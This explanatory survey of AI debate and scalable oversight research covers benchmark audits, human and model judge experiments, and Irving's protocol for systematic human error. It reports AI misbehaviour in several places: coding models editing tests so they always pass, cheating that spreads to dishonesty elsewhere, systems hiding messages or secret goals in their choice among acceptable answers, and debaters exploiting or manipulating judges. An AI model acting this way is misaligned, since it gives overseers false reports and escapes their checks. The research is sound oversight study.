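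Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far. In a later audit of 100 statements that were not open problems, the team found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could make a failure look like a success. Three in 100 is a low rate, but reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution. Judgements about designs and objectives can't be written in a language like Lean, and often there are no experts with comparable knowledge to check them.

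The Lean version of Problem 124 contained an unintended extra assumption, which did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use it. To find harmful mistakes, the team regularly has AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. People who inspect the results mostly find faults in the statements. So the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described is still necessary, but people now use it to check what a theorem says instead of how someone proved it. Writing the statements in advance also prevents people from adjusting them to suit their proofs. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra, a formal proof could confirm it against a statement that was already in the collection.

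*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when DeepMind assessed 200 candidate AI solutions to Erdős problems, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", and suggests complete Lean proofs as a remedy. Such proofs would rule out solutions with faulty reasoning but not valid solutions to the wrong problem, since a proof assistant checks only the encoded statement, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes. The LeanMarathon system receives its target statements in a separate file, so it doesn't choose what to prove.

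### A dataset for measuring coding ability

For about two years, AI developers widely treated SWE-bench Verified as a good dataset for measuring how well models write software. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to fix it. The fix succeeds if the code passes tests that the model cannot see.

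To turn "this is the right dataset" into M^O(x), let x be the 500 problems. For each problem, M queries experienced engineers about whether the tests would accept every correct repair and whether the description mentions everything the tests require. M outputs "yes" if at least 95% of the problems pass both checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar procedure from 2024, in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and OpenAI kept 500.

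If Alice won a debate about this M, developers would know that engineers would find nearly all the tests fair. But she should lose, because a later audit by OpenAI found many unfair tests. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. One set of tests, for example, looks for a function named "get_annotation", which isn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description had left out. For example, one problem's description covers a single fault, while its tests cover three.

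The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model had trouble with. But 82 faulty problems are already 16% of the 500, so M ends in "no". Debate should handle this kind of question well, because an honest Bob could start with the problems that good models fail, as the auditors did, and show the judge one unfair test.

No question in M covers the other fault that OpenAI found, which is that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code of one original repair. It also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its reasoning on one of these, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. Scores therefore partly measured memory. A dataset can become unsuitable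 in this way even if its text stays the same. Detecting the problem would require including the models' training data in x and adding a question about it to M. Even if the dataset were fair and no model had seen it, repairs to 12 Python projects might not represent coding ability, which also includes designing new programs and working in other languages.

A dataset with exact answers can still contain mistakes. FrontierMath consists of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, and a program compares each answer with the stored one. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It had planned a full human review of the flagged problems before releasing the corrected set. The update of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42%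 of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Debate divides the work in roughly the same way, with AI systems raising objections and people ruling on them. This division evidently helped here once people knew what counted as an error.

### A reward for passing tests

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. The simplest M runs the tests on a model's solution and answers "yes" if they all pass. But Li and colleagues note that when a training environment has even slight mistakes in its setup, AI systems often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass. M would still answer "yes" for such a solution, and an honest debate would confirm that answer.

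This M evaluates a solution, but the claim is about the reward. A better M takes the reward as its input, collects 1,000 solutions that earned it in training, has engineers check whether each one solves the problem as described, and outputs "yes" if at least 990 do. A solution with edited tests would then count against the reward. If Alice won, the developers would have good evidence that the reward nearly always matched their engineers' judgment of the solutions from that training run.

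They would know less about the next run, because a stronger model may find a way to cheat that the first one missed, so a reward that was right for one model can be wrong for its successor. They also wouldn't know how the training affected the model's other behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which systems that had learned to cheat in coding tasks went on to act dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to coding. A reward that produced ten cheating solutions in a thousand would pass the better M, whether or not those ten had taught the model to cheat elsewhere. Developers can add tests of the model's behaviour in other settings, but they have to specify those settings in M, and the damage may appear in one they didn't list.

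### A choice between two training designs

Suppose a developer is deciding how to train a coding assistant. Design A rewards the assistant when its finished code passes hidden tests, while design B rewards it for each step that a reviewer approves. Alice claims that B is the right design.

M could train a small model with each design, give both models the same 100 tasks and ask engineers to identify the honest solutions and the cheats. Suppose the model from design A solves 80 tasks honestly and cheats on 6, while the model from design B solves 70 honestly and cheats on 1. M would then score each design by taking its number of honest solutions and subtracting a penalty for each cheat.

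| Honest solutions that one cheat cancels out | Score of design A | Score of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 69 |
| 2 | 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 62 | 67 |

Design A is better if a cheat cancels out fewer than two honest solutions, and design B if a cheat cancels out more than two. Asking which design is "better" instead of which is "right" still requires knowing how many a cheat cancels out. M can find this number by asking people how many solved tasks they would give up to avoid one cheat, provided they have a settled view. A win for B would then show that it did better in a small trial by a standard the developer's own staff endorse, which is worth knowing.

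If Alice can propose the standard herself, she may be able to win with either design, because reviewers might find a penalty of one reasonable and also a penalty of three. If both claims were debated, the developer would see this and learn that the decision depends on how bad a cheat is.

The trial also can't show whether a full-sized model would behave like the small one, or whether some third design is better than both. Reviewers may miss some cheats, and design B might even teach the assistant to write steps that reviewers like. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call this kind of work "fuzzy", meaning that it has no clear evaluation criteria and that people judge it in systematically flawed ways. They argue that AI safety research involves many such tasks, so automating it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even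 if no AI system was trying to sabotage the work. In the SWE-bench case, engineers agreed on what an unfair test was once someone showed them one, but Bob may have no equally plain fact to point to when the choice is between training designs.

### Many answers that all pass

Even a correct M leaves Alice a choice if many answers satisfy it. Suppose M identifies every good training plan, and a plan involves ten decisions with two equally good options each. Then 1,024 plans satisfy M. A debate can establish that Alice's plan is one of them, but she can pick whichever one best serves her own goals.

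Pfau and Irving named this the *exploitable search problem* in *Unexploitable search* (2025). In their example, researchers ask an AI system which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system consistently avoids mentioning things the researchers have overlooked. Similarly, a coding model might choose correct programs that make later attacks easier or contain hidden messages. Debating each answer separately would not reveal a plan that extends over many answers.

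One description of the problem is that the system may earn nearly the highest reward available while maximising a secret reward of its own. Another is that it may use its choice of answer to convey information. Choosing among 1,024 acceptable plans conveys 10 bits, so a hundred such answers could carry a hidden message of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text.

A commenter on the post objects that the research example is a case of poor performance. If people would recognise the overlooked problem when someone pointed it out, then advice that mentioned it would be better, and training could reward that advice. A debate could expose the omission for the same reason. According to the reply, this is true of some cases, but in others the system's reasons may be too hard to explain to a person, or the harm may come from several steps that each look innocent.

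Stricter criteria would reduce Alice's freedom. Each requirement that rules out half of the remaining plans removes one bit, so ten such requirements would leave a single plan. But every added requirement is another judgement about what makes a plan right, and that judgement would be arbitrary if the plans really are equally good.

Pfau and Irving instead want the system to choose among good answers at random, so that its choice serves no purpose. Simply rewarding variety is unreliable, because a model can vary the names in a program without changing anything that affects safety. They propose a game:

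1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't label her answer evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins provided he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil.

Suppose there are eight equally good answers and Bob's rule labels one of them. If Alice always gives the same answer, Bob labels that one and wins every time. If she picks at random, he wins one time in eight, and no other strategy guarantees her a better result. Pfau and Irving also assume that near every harmful answer there is a harmless one with a similar score, which would make at least half of Alice's answers harmless when she picks at random.

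They call one half a weak goal, and the commenter argues that the game could even make things worse. Bob can label harmless answers evil as easily as harmful ones, so an Alice who would always have been harmless might have to give harmful answers half the time. The reply is that most rules Bob could choose have nothing to do with safety, and that choosing randomly among high-scoring answers would probably produce mostly harmless ones. On this view, the game's main benefit is that it makes it hard for Alice to pursue the same hidden aim across many questions. The commenter would rather penalise a system for departing from what a careful person would have written, but that requires capable people to write the answers used for comparison, and it keeps the system close to their level.

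Pfau and Irving don't know how well the game works for players with limited computing power. An experiment suggested in the discussion would help to find out. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with security holes, then train it on the game, and check whether the holes became as rare as they were before the imitation training.

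## When the judge is a fallible human

A debate can establish what the procedure M would return if people answered its questions. To learn the truth about a drug or a dataset this way, developers also need those people to answer correctly. This was the third premise in the argument that debate's guarantee extends to judgements of rightness. But people make mistakes, and they often all make the same mistake.

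Suppose M checks whether at least 50 of 99 studies are sound by asking people about each one. People approve 66, so M outputs "yes". But nobody notices that 17 of the approved studies relied on the same faulty blood test. Only 49 are sound, so the correct answer is "no".

M returns "yes", and Alice can defend that answer. She reports the 66 approvals, all of which match what people would say, and the judge confirms whichever study Bob picks. If she knew about the blood test and truthfully reported 49 sound studies, Bob could pick one of the 17 she had rejected. The judge would find nothing wrong with it, and Alice would lose. Alice therefore wins by predicting the judge's answers, whether or not they are right. Completeness and soundness still hold, because in the theorems a claim is true if it agrees with M^O(x).

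The majority rule gives some protection, since 16 of the 66 approvals could be wrong without changing the verdict. If each approval had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 17 or more would be wrong in only about one in 5,000 reviews. But a shared blind spot can cause all 17 errors at once.

Developers can improve M by letting Bob explain his objection before people answer. If people recognise the faulty blood test once he points it out, they reject the 17 studies and M returns "no". This fails if they dismiss the objection or if Alice persuades them to ignore it. A dishonest Bob could also persuade them to reject sound studies.

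Irving separates two questions about debate: whether the full computation would be safe if developers ran it without shortcuts, and whether debate training leads to that computation. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe regardless of the protocol. His example is AI safety research, where many organisations plan to rely on methods like debate and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If reviewers approve weak schemes for this reason, debaters will learn to defend them.

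### Allowing for wrong answers

Irving proposed a partial remedy in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The fraction is relative to a fixed distribution of questions, μ:

P(O answers x wrongly) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

The protocol also lets Bob choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace O's answer with any other. Since he can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong, Alice cannot rely on their mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in an ε-fraction of the answers.

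In the example, let μ give each of the 99 studies equal weight. If ε is 10%, Bob can overrule people on nine studies, which leaves Alice with 57 approvals, so she wins with a false claim. If ε is 20%, he can overrule them on 19, which leaves her with 47, and she loses. But she would also lose if all 66 approved studies were sound, because she would need at least 69 approvals to be sure of winning. The protocol therefore protects against human error only if ε is at least as large as the true error rate, and a larger ε makes more true claims impossible to defend.

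Bob's set may contain far more questions than anyone could list, so Irving's solution uses cross-examination. After Bob has seen the main question, the other parties can ask a saved copy of him, called Cliff, whether he rejects a particular question to O. They also test Cliff on questions drawn from μ. If ε is 1%, he should reject no more than about 10 in 1,000.

Cliff must work out in advance which answers to distrust, which could be very hard. Irving sees no clear way to let him decide as the debate proceeds, because different branches may involve overlapping questions to O. When computing power is limited, the protocol also covers only the sets of errors that the debaters can describe efficiently. Irving expects that a meaningful guarantee would remain, but is not confident.

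The choice of μ is also a problem. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally get or the distribution that trained debaters put to them, and these may be very different. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, but Alice learns to steer every debate towards the remaining 1%. The people in those debates are then wrong every time. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, so they know the second distribution, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those unusual questions correctly.

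### Can anyone measure the error rate?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, asked in a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* how developers would choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. But Dai objected that nobody knows the true answers to many of the questions that debates would put to people, so people's answers to them can't be checked.

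Irving suggested two approaches. If a larger or more expert team with more time can produce better answers, developers who know μ can use those answers to estimate how often the ordinary ones are wrong. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want from it, then lower it a little. He conceded that the second approach "isn't amazing".

The first approach can detect only the errors that extra effort removes. Specialists who re-examined the 66 approvals would find the 17 mistakes if they knew about the problem with the blood test, but if they trusted the test, they would find none and report an error rate of zero. The second approach sets ε to whatever Alice's useful arguments can withstand, without measuring human error, so ε may be lower than the rate at which people are wrong.

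Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough for the protocol. In his analogy, O can tell whether any computer program eventually stops, the debate is about one program, and μ spreads its weight evenly over all programs. Bob can then overrule every answer that bears on this program, because those answers make up a tiny fraction of the total. Unless Alice can settle the question without O, she loses even if O never makes a mistake. The analogy assumes that Bob chooses which answers to overrule after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

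Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, argued that a single error rate is too simple a model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. Alice may therefore be able to cause errors as well as find them. If she can, an error rate measured before the debate would no longer apply.

### The safety case

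These assumptions support a safety case sketch based on debate, which Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI agent that a company uses internally for AI research, on tasks that would take a person about 5 to 15 days. The company trains the agent by debate, uses it only where a few bad decisions can do little harm, and continues training it during use.

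For debate to reward correct answers during training, Buhl and colleagues assume that people give good answers to the questions they are asked. They also assume that the problem of obfuscated arguments is solved and that training explores enough strategies, so that a model cannot do well by deliberately holding back. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) puts it, the argument depends on debate supplying "a trusted reward signal". Continued training then keeps the agent's error rate low during use, but the judges also define what counts as an error. If they share a false belief about what makes an experiment sound, continued training will reinforce it.

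Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch, and they present its gaps as a research agenda. One critic objects that even good human answers may not be enough, because many sensible small judgements could still add up to a strange conclusion. On this view, an ideal debate, with every branch followed to the end, would need to reach the truth.

The sketch limits the agent to conceptual and empirical questions and excludes those that involve value judgements, but the boundary is hard to draw. One of its sample tasks is to determine what rule or structure is appropriate for storing context when an agent operates a computer. This looks like ordinary engineering, but it involves a value judgement. A larger store might make the agent more accurate but slower, so the appropriate design depends partly on how much the company values speed.

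### When people face unfamiliar questions

In a discussion of the safety case sketch, Dai worried that debates could raise kinds of questions that people have never considered. People might give confused answers, or a debater might find an input that manipulates them. People can deal with new questions through philosophical reasoning, but only slowly.

Irving broadly agreed with this concern and suggested formalising parts of a subject as a partial answer. People would check a specification while it still dealt with familiar matters, then use programs and proofs based on it, rather than their own judgment, to answer some of the later questions.

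Dai replied that proposed formal solutions to philosophical problems have a poor record. His examples were decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis. Both looked promising at first, but closer examination revealed flaws. He knew of no such formalisation that had held up over time.

Irving thought both philosophical theories had held up in the way Newton's physics has, which is wrong but gives good answers over a wide range. Dai replied that nobody can state formally where the philosophical theories are right, and that an AI system that relied on Newton for all its physics could fail disastrously, especially if it had adversaries.

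Irving responded that people can often know the limits of a theory before they have a better one. Physicists knew the energies and distances at which they had tested Newton's theory. Debaters might similarly be able to show a judge that a question lies outside the range in which a theory has proved reliable, even if the judge could not follow the theory that would answer it. The system would then decline to answer, which would make it less capable. Irving considered this tolerable unless success required perfect solutions, for example because rival AI systems already had the better theory. He said he was not at all confident in this picture.

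The reply is more convincing for physics than for judgements of rightness. A physicist can say that nobody has tested a theory above a certain energy. We have no comparable scale for how far a new training objective is from the ones people have judged successfully before, so deciding whether it is outside the tested range would itself require judgement.

Another participant distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer until people deliberate about what they want. The participant put ethics in the second group and considered choosing how to deliberate a separate problem from making debate work. If that is right, people's answers to such questions have no error rate for ε to bound. At most, we could measure how often people's quick answers differ from those they would give after longer deliberation, and this depends on the kind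 of deliberation.

### Judges who have not read the story

Most experiments have given the debaters information that the judge lacks. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, each 5,000 to 8,000 words long. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the stories and could show the judge verified quotations. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) reports that judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence matched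 their accuracy better. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2024 with language models as debaters. Human judges again did better with debate, and model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the model judge less accurate. Michael criticises this comparison because the model judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. A judge who believes the adviser that often regardless of the evidence scores 50%, however good the adviser is. Samuel Arnesen, Michael and a colleague therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, as well as the debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Stronger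 debaters still improved the judge's accuracy.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton had weak models judge stronger ones on a wider range of questions, covering mathematics, coding, logic and images as well as hidden texts. Debate still beat consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. The team noted that they had tested debate only as a way to reach answers and had no direct evidence about using it to train models.

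Debate suits stories with hidden text because the debaters can settle a dispute by finding a single quotation that the judge can understand. With exam questions, the judge has to evaluate an argument that may be beyond its ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) similarly found that, on questions about common misconceptions, the outcome depended on the judge's general ability and hardly at all on the debaters'.

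### People who trust the machine too much

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied judges who know that an AI system is usually right. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a language model answered factual questions better than people or the model alone. Participants who answered correctly had taken fewer conversational turns on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), although the original researchers had attributed the improvement partly to participants' skill at cross-examining the model.

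Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, and a model is right 75% of the time. The person scores 70% alone, the model scores 75%, and together they score 85%, even though the person caught none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't answer. On questions that only the model can answer, the two together do no better than the model alone.

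In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it scored 69%. People who also read a very short debate, with one argument for each answer, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

The main experiment recruited 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. They saw GPT-4's answers and could research them online for as long as they needed over several weeks. Half also received research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its claims, but these gave no overall advantage. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This counts against Irving's hope of measuring human error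 by giving people more time, though he had in mind expert teams and these were laypeople working alone.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they did not test multi-round debates and that their results provide little evidence about such methods. Recchia has since studied debate with three co-authors in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

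### A little checking can hurt

A small experiment in April 2026 gave the judge something like the theorems' oracle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could see the descriptions, debated each question three times. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not see the descriptions but could ask another copy of the 70B model a few yes-or-no questions about whether the text supported a debater's claim.

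| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest wins with the larger judge | Dishonest wins with the smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse when they could check a little than in the baseline, where they could check nothing. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but it judged only 39 debates under that condition.

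The larger judge's new mistakes mostly came from misleading answers. In one debate, it asked whether the text said a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentions the payment but no dispute. The answer was "no", which undermined the honest debater. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as support for the wrong answer.

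The theorems rule out the smaller judge's mistake, because Bob chooses the step to check and a rule fixed in advance determines how the answer affects the verdict. In this experiment, the judge chose the question and decided how much the answer mattered. But the theorems don't protect against the larger judge's mistake, because nothing in them corrects a wrong answer from O.

### Five hundred human judges

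Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, with 507 human judges, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that laypeople seldom know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. In the consultancy baseline, a single copy argued for one statement.

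| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question about the same claim | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant, but the one in the second row is less impressive than it looks. That group started below 50%, so it would have gained almost nine of its 16 points if everyone had guessed again at random. The percentages imply 92 judges, and with so few, a final score of 57.6% is within the margin of error of guessing. By a standard test, a gap as large as the one between the final scores for debate and consultancy would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Another group's result is more encouraging, with accuracy rising from 52% to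 63% after the debate, but Carro and colleagues found the gain was not significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

Across two of the groups, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Developers could therefore choose to act only on confident verdicts, but they would have to discard more than 70% of all verdicts.

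The experiments with model judges test systematic error more directly. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold a false view of the topic. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%, so both were still usually wrong. These judges may have been playing a part, so they only roughly imitate people who sincerely hold mistaken beliefs. Among judges without such instructions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%.

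Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that juries could protect debate against a judge's systematic errors. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven model judges, and the larger panels were not significantly more accurate. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a judge who was the only one with the right answer abandoned it more often (26% of the time) than a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer (18%). Discussion improved accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and assigned different backgrounds.

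*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) helps explain why extra judges add so little. It measured how strongly the errors of model judges coincide, on a scale where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err together. On one set of grading tasks outside debate, juries of copies of a single Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97. Juries from different model families also did worse than independent errors would predict. When judges nearly always make the same mistakes, a majority vote among many of them is much less reliable than the number of judges suggests.

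### Code, logic and trained debaters

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested model judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The pairs that benefited included Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge, which are close in ability. In their version of debate, the critic decides whether to oppose the answer. A reader commented that this was closer to assisted grading than to debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The study therefore provides little evidence about how debate would work against a determined liar.

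Elasky and Nakasako also got mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. The theorems exclude cases where both debaters are wrong by assuming that one side is honest and competent.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, and Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained debaters on math problems with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as one would expect if training rewards them for predicting the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method in which an AI model grades the answers.

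### Too weak to detect obfuscated arguments

Irving considers the experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments "too underpowered in various ways" to detect the problem. He has said that Barnes's team set a higher standard of success in its 2020 trials than some later work did.

The designs above support his claim. An obfuscated argument needs many steps whose truth neither debater can settle. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each debate was at most 600 words long, and the claims were simple facts that the debaters probably knew from training. In the tests with hidden texts, the honest debater could usually find the passage that mattered. A debater had little opportunity to build an argument whose flaw could not be found and, without training, little reason to learn how. Irving hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke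 such arguments.

### Every test had an answer key

In all the experiments whose designs are described here, the researchers measured accuracy against answers fixed before the debates began.

| Experiment | Questions | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Short stories | An existing reading comprehension test |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Stories, mathematics, coding, logic and images | Existing tests |
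| Recchia and colleagues | Law, surgery and translation | Two-choice questions with set answers |
| The April 2026 experiment | Invented worlds | The model that wrote the questions |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | Statements the researchers took from reliable sources |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code, logic and mathematics | Problems with checkable answers |

Carro and colleagues explain that without a correct answer, researchers can see whether a debate changed people's minds but not whether it improved their judgement. The only debate experiment they know of that used subjective questions is an earlier study of their own. It measured how persuasive debaters were when they argued for or against their own prior beliefs, so it did not test accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions, or when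 judges already hold strong opinions.

The experiments therefore test whether a judge can recover an answer that somebody already has. To test judgements of rightness this way, the researchers would first have to decide which design or dataset was right. If a judge disagreed with them, the judge might have misunderstood the debate or might want something different from the design. A score of 90% would mean that judges agreed with the researchers 90% of the time.

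Researchers could test debate on judgements that later evidence overturned. For example, they could give debaters what was known about SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and see whether the debaters bring up the unfair tests that OpenAI's audit later found. The debaters would have to be models trained before the audit, since later models might remember it. This would test whether debate can find faults that everyone had overlooked, but not whether it can help a developer who already knows the faults of two training designs decide which ones are more acceptable.

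Michael doubts that truthful answers from debate would be enough to align an AI system with what people want. What a person asks for may differ from what they want, and what they want now may differ from what they would want after reflection. Nobody has a source of correct answers about what a person would want after reflection, because the person who has done that reflection is not available to give feedback. He proposes experiments in which people write down what they want from a system, reflect on it with an AI model's help, revise it, and later judge whether the revision was better. Michael concedes that a model could manipulate someone into saying it was, and that researchers would first have to work out when these judgments can be trusted.
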